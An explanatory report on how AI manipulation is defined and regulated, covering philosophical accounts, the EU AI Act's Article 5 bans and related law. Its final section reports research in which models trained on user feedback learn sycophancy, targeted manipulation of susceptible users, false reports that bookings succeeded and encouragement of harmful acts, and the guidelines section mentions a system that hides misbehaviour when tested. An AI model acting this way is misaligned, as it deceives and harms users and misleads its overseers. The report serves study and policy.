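# Regulating manipulation by AI systems: what the rules must cover and how coverage can be checked

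## Manipulation, persuasion and what it means for a rule to cover a harm

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's judgement. Until recently, philosophers discussed it mostly in debates about medical consent, advertising and politics. It became a question for AI regulation once software could hold a conversation. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The European Union has banned some manipulative uses of AI, and several developers test their models for manipulative behaviour. How much these measures achieve depends on what counts as manipulation and whether a rule's wording covers the cases that worry people.

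### Models, products and training on human ratings

A chatbot has two layers, the model and the product. The model is a large neural network that has learned to produce text from examples. The product, which regulators usually call a system, is what a person uses. It combines the model with the company's standing instructions, an interface, filters and perhaps a memory of earlier chats. The same model can behave differently in a bank's help desk and in a companion app. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and varied only its instructions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was most manipulative when its instructions told it to be.

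Developers first train the model to predict text. People then rate its answers, typically by picking the better of two, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Engineers call this second stage reinforcement learning from human feedback. It makes chatbots far more useful, but the score tracks what raters like, which is not always what is true or good for them, so the training can produce behaviour the developer did not intend. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that such training can promote false confidence and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the facts.

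### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense that Akbulut and colleagues use, is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including through good reasons. Some authors use the word only for influence through good reasons, which causes confusion. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's capacity to reason, whether or not it succeeds. Deception is causing someone to hold false beliefs, and it is a form of manipulation when deliberate. Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact but removes every acceptable alternative. Nudging changes the setting of a choice, such as which dish sits at eye level in a cafeteria, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much.

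Actual conversations mix these forms of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Each boundary between the forms also has cases that are hard to classify.

A chatbot that helps people stop smoking can frighten them with true facts without manipulating them, because fear in proportion to a real danger can help a person decide well. It becomes manipulative when it exaggerates the danger or saves its message for when the user is least able to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists heightening someone's fear of an option among the tactics commonly called manipulative, but notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. Susser,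 Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), defend such warnings on cigarette packets because an ordinary smoker can tell why the picture is there and roughly how it works. They would call the same warning manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print it.

A hotel's sales bot that announces "only two rooms left" when there are forty causes a false belief. If the hotel wrote that line, it is easy to say who deliberately misled the customer. If the hotel told the bot only to raise bookings and the bot invented the shortage, the customer is just as misled, but it is hard to find anyone who did so deliberately. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining manipulative outputs as those that exploit biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. That definition covers the invented shortage. It may also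 cover a true "two rooms left" beside a flashing countdown, which a ban on false statements would miss.

A chatbot that acts as a friend may sulk when its user says goodnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this tactic in its list of manipulative tactics, under the name "emotional blackmail". "Coercion" is too strong a word, because the user can close the app. By the reasoning that Susser and colleagues apply to open guilt trips, it would not be manipulation either, because the pressure is not hidden and a user who sees it and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. However, El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so a display of hurt feelings always carries some risk of deception.

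Nudges are even harder to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow, just as a chatbot has to list some option first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some influence being unavoidable does not make every influence acceptable. Passengers on a crowded subway cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately pushes a rival for a job out of the door. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, and they think most nudges recommended by the best-known advocates of nudging do neither.

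### Four accounts, and whether anyone must intend it

Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising, at least as films portray it, but little else, since people do deliberate when a friend nags them or plays on their guilt. In looser versions of the idea, manipulation damages reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Sunstein's definition does not require intent, though some similar definitions do. The weak point of his definition is the word "sufficiently", which, as Susser and colleagues note, requires a value judgement.

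Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it or could not easily become aware of it. The hiding must be intentional. They also count influence as manipulation only if it succeeds, so an investigator would have to establish what went on in the target's mind. They therefore turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, which is a standard a regulator can use. Recent technical work still emphasizes covertness. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, looks for a concealed aim, such as selling an upgrade, behind an offer of help.

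The main critic of the view that manipulation must stay hidden is Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, who borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The tactic is obvious, and she cancels the trip. Klenk adds that, on this view, an act no longer counts as manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether someone has manipulated depends on how alert the target is. Policy would then focus more on educating the public and less on restraining the people who manipulate. This seems a serious objection for anyone drafting a rule, and the sulking companion is an example of the problem.

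A third account, from the philosopher Robert Noggle, defines manipulation by the faulty mental state it aims to produce. The manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as Iago does when he gives Othello a false suspicion and makes him jealous because of it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes the account as requiring that an agent intentionally influence the recipient's attitudes. The account explains trickery well but pressure less well, because nagging can work without introducing any error. In 2025 Noggle widened it to cover choices that people make against their better judgement.

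Klenk proposes carelessness instead. On this account M manipulates S when two conditions hold:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method;
- M disregards whether that method would reveal to S any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The first condition requires only that M aim to have an effect. M need not intend to deceive, hide or harm, and need not be conscious of the disregard. Klenk applies this to notifications from a meditation app. The designers manipulate users if they chose the notifications to raise engagement "no matter what", but not if they chose them to show users a reason to meditate. Much ordinary selling counts as manipulation on this test, which Klenk accepts because the account does not treat all manipulation as wrong.

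Accounts of manipulation that require an intention are hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that raise sales or votes. It could well settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could conclude that manipulation never required intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it does so only in a looser sense. One could also fault the designers for taking too little care. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same difficulty for conversations that mislead people without any identifiable human intention to do so. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than people ordinarily face.

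For law, the appeal to care looks the most promising of these answers, because it identifies a person or company that could have acted differently. A legislature also doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that government should regulate.

### Process harm and outcome harm

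El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways influence can harm someone. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative method itself, which undermines the user's autonomy even if the resulting choice turns out well. Outcome harm is the damage, such as lost money or an injury, that follows when the influence changes what someone believes or does.

Either kind of harm can occur without the other. Honest argument does no process harm but can still end badly, as when someone accepts sound reasons for a healthier diet and then develops an eating disorder. On this view, manipulation always does process harm but does not always do the other kind. For example, a chatbot that shames a user into taking a walk wrongs the user slightly but may improve their health.

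Company policies have mostly targeted outcomes, for instance by forbidding text that encourages self-harm. This works for clear cases, but outcomes depend heavily on the user. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer cannot see those consequences before release, but it can examine what its model writes. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore recommend also examining the process of manipulation, and add that manipulative methods are likely to lead to bad outcomes anyway. Later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues weakened that last claim, because how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's minds. A rule that covers only the method or only the harm may therefore miss the other. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the EU's rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

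El-Sayed and colleagues also claim a widespread consensus against process harm, but this somewhat overstates the agreement. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, in courtship for example, is benign. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The more common position is that manipulation is presumptively wrong but that other considerations can outweigh this. Few would blame an interrogator, for example, who tricks a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. A lawmaker who accepts the presumption has a reason to act before anyone can point to an injury, while one who rejects it will want to see damage first.

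### The five elements of coverage

A rule covers a harm if its scope, trigger, threshold, duty and required evidence all reach that harm. If any of them does not, the rule has a coverage gap.

Suppose an adult stays up an extra hour every night because a chatbot acts cold and hurt whenever the conversation ends. The developer never asked for this behaviour, but the model learned it because its training rewarded longer conversations. The table gives five hypothetical wordings, each of which would make a rule fail to cover this case even if the rest of the rule were perfect.

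| Element | What it settles | A wording that misses the case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which products and companies the rule binds, and whom it protects | "Products marketed as companions", when this user has befriended a general-purpose assistant |
| Trigger | Which conduct or event brings the rule into play | "Designed to manipulate", when the behaviour emerged in training |
| Threshold | How serious the matter must be | "Severe psychological injury", when each user loses an hour's sleep |
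| Duty | What the company must then do | "Inform users that they are talking to an AI", when the user knows this and stays up regardless |
| Evidence | What someone must show, and from which records | "On complaint by the user", when people attached to the chatbot rarely complain |

The philosophical disputes recur in how legislatures define these elements. A rule that defines manipulation as hidden influence does not cover open sulking. Requiring manipulation to have succeeded makes the evidence much harder to collect, and counting only outcome harm excludes cases that involve only process harm. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares conceptions of manipulation to searchlights, which bring some phenomena into view and leave others in the dark, and argues that different conceptions imply different regulatory requirements.

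A rule can also cover too much. A ban on every influence that is careless about people's reasons would cover the sulking chatbot, but also much of ordinary advertising. AI safety researchers had deliberately made an earlier definition of manipulation broad, on the principle that covering more phenomena leads to safer designs. Klenk similarly objects that their definition risks overburdening designers with requirements and blurring what manipulation is.

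## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, condition by condition

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 5 contains a short list of outright bans, two of which concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that does significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

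The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published in February 2025 and adopted that July, give the fullest account of what they mean. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading, but national authorities will start from them. The Commission asks for the bans to be interpreted narrowly throughout, because breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines.

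Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these things are true:

- someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive;
- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, which means that it appreciably impairs their ability to decide in an informed way and they decide differently as a result;
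- the distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission also asks for a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, treats this link as a fifth condition. That seems right, because a case can fail for lack of this link alone.

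### Placing on the market, putting into service and use

Few manipulative products would fall outside the ban's scope. A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the Union, whether or not it charges, including through a website or another company's software. "Use" covers the system's whole life after release and, as the European Commission reads it, any misuse, foreseeable or not. The ban covers general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised products, and systems under open-source licences are not exempt.

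Providers and deployers are each responsible for what they control. A provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. The Commission also expects providers to build in safeguards and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. A deployer who ignores such a contract is still liable.

All but one of the Act's exclusions are narrow. A laboratory may build a deceptive model to study it, because the Act does not apply to research and testing before release, but this exclusion does not cover tests on the public in real-world conditions. People who use AI only for private purposes have no duties as deployers. Criminal activity never counts as private, so a fraudster who runs a romance scam through a chatbot is not exempt. The broad exclusion is for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an influence operation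 by an intelligence service would be outside the Act however manipulative it was. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that all of these exclusions survived the amendments of summer 2026.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The European Commission defines subliminal techniques as those that work outside conscious awareness, so that the person does not notice the influence, how it works or what it does to their decisions. The standard examples are an image that flashes past too quickly to register and a spoken message masked by other sounds. The Commission also includes "misdirection", which draws attention to one thing so that the person misses another, and "temporal manipulation", which alters a user's sense of time to make them impatient or dependent. A chatbot that only writes text can't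 flash images, so its techniques could probably count as subliminal only under these two looser categories.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are those whose design or objective aim is to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or moments when someone is easy to sway. The Commission's examples include background sound that raises a user's anxiety and messages tailored to an individual's personal data. Nobody has to intend harm, and the Commission holds that a technique can qualify if the system learned it without any human intending the system to manipulate.

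The influence doesn't have to be hidden either. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to cases where people know that they are being influenced but cannot control or resist it. EU law therefore avoids the difficulty that Klenk found in defining manipulation as hidden influence, and a companion app that openly makes users feel guilty for logging off at bedtime could fall under the ban. The Commission isn't wholly consistent about this, because elsewhere it describes the "primarily covert nature" of the influence as a key element of Article 5(1)(a). A company accused of openly making users feel guilty would presumably cite that passage in its defence.

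Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. One example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. Another is a system that detects when evaluators are testing it, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Article 50 of the Act separately requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deployers to label deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images, audio or video. Labels reduce the risk of deception, but the Commission notes that a labelled deepfake or chatbot may still distort behaviour enough for the ban to apply.

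Chatbots also state falsehoods unintentionally, which engineers call hallucinations. The European Commission's guidelines say that a system which "incidentally" produces false information "may not" count as deceptive, in particular where the provider has properly explained its limits and built in safeguards, and where nobody intends or deploys it for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. A warning to users would not meet all of these conditions by itself, although the Future of Privacy Forum summarises the guidelines as exempting hallucinations whenever the provider has given one.

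The word "incidentally" also matters. The hotel bot that was told only to raise bookings invented a shortage of rooms. If it invents shortages at random, that looks like hallucination. But if it has learned that claiming a shortage sells rooms, and does so with hesitant customers, the false claim is hard to defend as "incidental". Telling the two apart would require records of many conversations, since a single transcript would look the same in either case.

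### Material distortion, and what counts as lawful persuasion

A technique materially distorts behaviour when it substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission includes effects on opinions and beliefs when it discusses distortion, but the Act itself refers to a decision. The ban would therefore be hard to apply to a chatbot that talks someone into a false belief they never act on.

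Much of the test comes from consumer law. An authority must prove that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, but not that it did. It judges that likelihood from scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-world effects, normally considering the average member of the group that the system affects. In a 2024 case about an Italian bank, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions. But the average is of little use when a system writes a different message for each person, so the Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals instead.

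The ban covers AI systems with the "objective or effect" of distorting behaviour, so an authority needs to show only one of the two. The objective can be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, and it need not appear in any marketing or technical documents. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot, built to encourage exercise, that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them into training without rest or water. Even though the provider intended none of this, the ban applies if it is reasonable to expect that certain users will follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions.

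The ban does not cover what the Commission calls "lawful persuasion", meaning influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information and leaves people able to weigh it. Appeals to emotion are allowed. Consent can also make a difference. For example, a language-learning program may use subliminal techniques if it tells users so and they freely agree. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and compliance with data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour. But an advertiser does manipulate shoppers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

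The Commission describes persuasion as an exchange that benefits both sides, in which the system explains its objectives and how it works. Much honest selling would fall short of this standard, but such influence is still legal unless it meets every condition of the ban.

### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it has to be significant. The Act does not say what that means. The European Commission borrows its answer from other areas of EU law, citing two judgments about protected natural sites, and arrives at five considerations:

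- how severe the harm is, including the way different harms combine;
- the context and the cumulative effect of repeated actions;
- the scale and intensity of the harm, including how many people it affects;
- how vulnerable those people are;
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible.

Death, serious injury and incitement to self-harm clearly pass. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not, at least for an adult.

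The bedtime chatbot falls between these. One lost hour of sleep is trivial and reversible. But the Commission says that short-lived effects may matter more when they occur frequently, that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed, and that the distress caused by addictive design may lead to insomnia. A user who has slept badly for a year might therefore have a case. Despite the reference to scale, a million users who each slept badly for a week probably would not, because the guidelines also require that the effects on individuals always be "material and significant". This leaves a coverage gap for conversational AI, since a widely used product can do a small harm to each of very many people.

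The same threshold decides how the ban treats companion chatbots, which sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. The guidelines describe two of them. The first has a human-like design and responds to emotion, which makes it more appealing and keeps users engaged. The Commission places it outside the ban as long as it does not manipulate or deceive in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The second uses human-like features and emotional cues to influence users' feelings and makes them dependent, which can lead to harm as serious as suicidal behaviour. The Commission gives it as an example of psychological harm. The two products have nearly identical features but differ in what happens to their users, which a provider may not know at launch and a regulator may learn only from complaints or the company's data.

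Manipulation that does no significant harm is outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting causes temporary discomfort, but the health benefit outweighs it. Many philosophers would say that the chatbot still wrongs its users if it does this without their consent. Article 5(1)(a) requires a manipulative method, but process harm alone does not trigger the ban.

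### The causal link

The harm need not have happened yet, as long as the technique could plausibly distort behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely to follow. To judge this, the European Commission considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. Factors outside the provider's or deployer's control do not count. For example, a provider cannot be expected to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in their own life.

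This makes the ban work rather like a duty of care. A company that tests its product, explains its limits, gives users control and follows industry standards is much less likely to breach Article 5 than one that does nothing, even if both products sometimes manipulate. However, it also gives companies a reason not to look for harm, because harm that nobody looked for is easier to call unforeseeable. The Commission acknowledges that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say in whose favour.

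Causation will be especially hard to show for companion chatbots, because lonely or distressed people are more likely to seek them out. An authority would have to separate the chatbot's effects from the loneliness or distress that users already had.

### Age, disability and social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits a vulnerability stemming from someone's age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, with the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely to result. It does not require a special technique, or proof of an appreciable loss of the ability to make informed decisions. The European Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

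The guidelines give the most attention to children. One example is a toy that praises a child for completing increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing the furniture. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times its unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. For older people and people with disabilities, the typical cases are scams and expensive, useless treatments. Where the evidence of harm to vulnerable groups is uncertain, the Commission recommends precaution.

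"Specific social or economic situation" covers extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and can cover temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt. An algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes would exploit such a situation. Targeting people by phone model would not, because phone model is too weakly linked to poverty. Loneliness does not qualify either, since it can happen to anyone, but exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

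Where both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the case. Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the technique would work on people regardless of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b), and Article 5(1)(b) takes precedence if the technique targets a listed group. Companies should check the conditions in the law itself, because the German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, prints those of Article 5(1)(a) under both headings. This wrongly suggests that exploiting a child requires a subliminal or deceptive technique.

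### Does the ban cover too little?

According to an article in the *Emory International Law Review*, the ban covers too little. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, called on the EU to cover harm to society as well as to individuals.

Both criticisms had more force against the Commission's original proposal than against the law. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only where the system was meant to change behaviour. Article 5 of the proposal would not have banned a chatbot that talked a pensioner out of their savings in plain, audible words. The European Parliament pressed for the ban to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm and effects on groups. The final text also says "or the effect", so a company can no longer escape the ban by showing that it did not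 aim to change behaviour.

The phrase "group of persons" is a weaker answer to the Future of Life Institute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the phrase was meant to prevent discriminatory effects, and harm to a group of people is not the same as harm to society. If a popular assistant quietly leaves out facts that favour one party and a small share of its users vote differently as a result, the election may have a different winner even though nobody is injured, distressed or poorer. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that automated profiling of voters can significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them.

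The European Commission's guidelines say that broader harm to society may compound harm to individuals. They give the example of a chatbot that feeds misinformation to a vulnerable group until the resulting polarisation ends in violence, but people are hurt in that example. A regulator could try to rely on the Act's references to democracy, though the instruction to read the bans narrowly weighs against this. The criticism that the ban covers too little therefore still seems correct for elections.

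There is a case for leaving the gap open, because a ban on distorting public opinion, backed by the highest fines in the Act, could reach much ordinary political speech. Other laws also already restrict the most obvious abuses. For instance, the EU's regulation on political advertising forbids targeting voters online on the basis of sensitive personal data. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the bans, treats a new ban as justified only if a harmful practice falls outside Article 5 and other EU law leaves a gap.

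The Commission found no immediate need for change on manipulation under that test. Just over 10% of the 547 respondents to its 2025 consultation proposed further bans. One proposal was to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but the Commission judged that this did not meet the threshold. It considers that Article 5 already covers the most harmful addictive designs and may cover the most harmful companion chatbots, and it has promised to monitor both.

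### What consumer, data protection and platform law add

Manipulation that does not meet the conditions of Article 5 may still be illegal, because three older laws overlap with the ban and none of them requires significant harm.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone, in any setting | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers dealing with a business | Only decisions about transactions |
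| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People whose personal data an organisation processes | No application without personal data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Users of online platforms | Only the platform's interface, and only where the other two laws do not apply |

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. It would probably cover the hotel bot, whose customers lose too little for Article 5 to apply. The directive doesn't cover manipulation outside commerce. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into operating in a particular way. The surgeon is not a consumer, so only the AI Act could apply.

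The Italian Competition Authority has already used the consumer rules on unfair practices to investigate DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI over the risk of hallucinations. It closed all three cases after the companies offered commitments, without finding an infringement. Under the guidelines on Article 5, the same conduct would probably have fallen outside the ban if the companies had disclosed it, so the older consumer law was more useful here.

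The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly, and European data protection authorities interpret fairness to rule out deceptive design. They found that TikTok had broken the principle by nudging children towards public settings. TikTok is contesting the decision before the Court of Justice. For AI, the principle matters most where a system uses data about a user to tailor its approach. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the principle does not require a high threshold of harm.

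Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits "dark patterns", interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their choices. The European Commission considers these examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques under the AI Act too, when they are likely to cause significant harm. But Article 25 binds only online platforms, which leaves out many stand-alone chatbots. It also governs interface design, whereas a conversational system influences users mostly through what it writes. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has begun. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the Commission fined the social network X in December 2025, partly because its paid blue checkmark deceives users and exposes them to scams.

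### Fines, amendments and enforcement in December 2026

A company that breaches Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Arthur Cox dates the penalties from 2 August 2025. They were largely unenforceable for the first year because, as the European Commission notes, the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026. Authorities can now act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

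Each Member State was supposed to name its authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They are best known for postponing the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026; Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They did not postpone the ban on manipulation. They also added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

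The new bans are drafted differently from the one on manipulation. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks them by releasing a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Nobody has to prove a distorted decision or significant harm to a particular person. An authority can try to reproduce the output and then inspect the safeguards. Manipulation is harder to recognise than a forbidden image, so this approach would not transfer directly, but it shows that the EU can base a ban on foreseeable behaviour and missing precautions.

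The amendments also changed which regulator would bring a case over a major chatbot. The AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, now supervises products built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, with some exceptions for sectors that have specialised supervisors. National authorities keep most other cases, including those against businesses that deploy someone else's chatbot.

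As of early December 2026, no authority or court appears to have applied Article 5(1)(a). When the European Commission consulted the Member States for its review, they said they had no practical experience or concrete cases from which to judge whether the bans work.

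## Manipulation that arises as a side effect of optimisation

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people without being told to. If a developer trains it only to produce replies that users approve of, or to prolong conversations, it can end up manipulating some users because doing so raised its score in training. The EU's ban in Article 5(1)(a) would apply most easily to a company that told its chatbot to manipulate people. Whether it also covers manipulation learned in this way depends largely on the meaning of "purposefully" and on how the behaviour comes about.

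### How training on approval can produce manipulation

A model trained on approval chooses its words partly at random, so its replies vary, and each round of training makes the better-rated ones more likely. A thumbs-up has the same effect whether the reply solved the user's problem or hid bad news. Training on engagement works the same way, except that the score is session length or whether the user comes back the next day.

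*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that models learn to write from novels and web pages that contain plenty of manipulation. Models will therefore occasionally produce manipulative replies by accident, and optimisation can then make such replies common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of every possible reply by a factor that grows with its reward:

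new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its replies, and the factor is 2 for replies that agree and 1 for replies that correct the mistake. Agreement rises to 0.4 out of 1.2, or 33%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 2%. But if the training pushed seven times as hard, the factor would be 2⁷, or 128, and agreement would rise from 1% to 56%. Training can therefore make a very rare behaviour the most common one, but it cannot create a behaviour that the model never produces.

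In this model, agreement with false beliefs increases exactly when the factor is higher, on average, for replies that agree than for replies that correct. Under light training, comparing average rewards is enough to predict whether agreement will increase. Under heavy training, a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest, so agreement may increase even when the average reward does not favour it. The theorem holds for any behaviour that someone can score, which would include manipulation. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

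### Why training can single out a few users

Most people dislike being manipulated, so on average their ratings discourage it, but a chatbot can treat users differently.

Suppose an ordinary reply wins approval from 70% of users. A manipulative reply wins approval from only 60% of most users, but from 95% of a susceptible 2%. The system could then behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Approval among most users (98%) | Approval among susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
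|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies to everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Manipulative replies to everyone | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |
| Manipulative replies to susceptible users only | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

Manipulating a susceptible user raises the chance of approval by 25 percentage points, and manipulating anyone else lowers it by 10. Manipulating everyone therefore raises the score only if more than about 29% of users are susceptible. If the system manipulates only the users it identifies as susceptible, only that group has to meet the threshold. Targeting can then raise the score however few users are susceptible, even if the system often misidentifies them. A remark about having nobody else to talk to might be enough of a clue.

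The company sees overall approval rise by half a point, which looks like a modest improvement, but every susceptible user now gets manipulative replies. Real training might not find so small a gain, since random variation could easily hide it.

### The 2024 experiments on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with other language models playing the users, which gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on the results. They used about 128,000 different opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

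The situations fell into four groups. In the first, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they rated it well for supporting them. In the second, the chatbot learned to tell customers that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed out of their sight. In the third, it learned to leave out the dangers when users were unsure whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. Before this training, the model had behaved well almost all the time, apart from some of its advice in the third group and a good deal of political flattery. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

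At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, whom the background text described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and independent ones, who rated the chatbot sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others suitable advice. This happened even when the background text did not say outright that the users were gullible.

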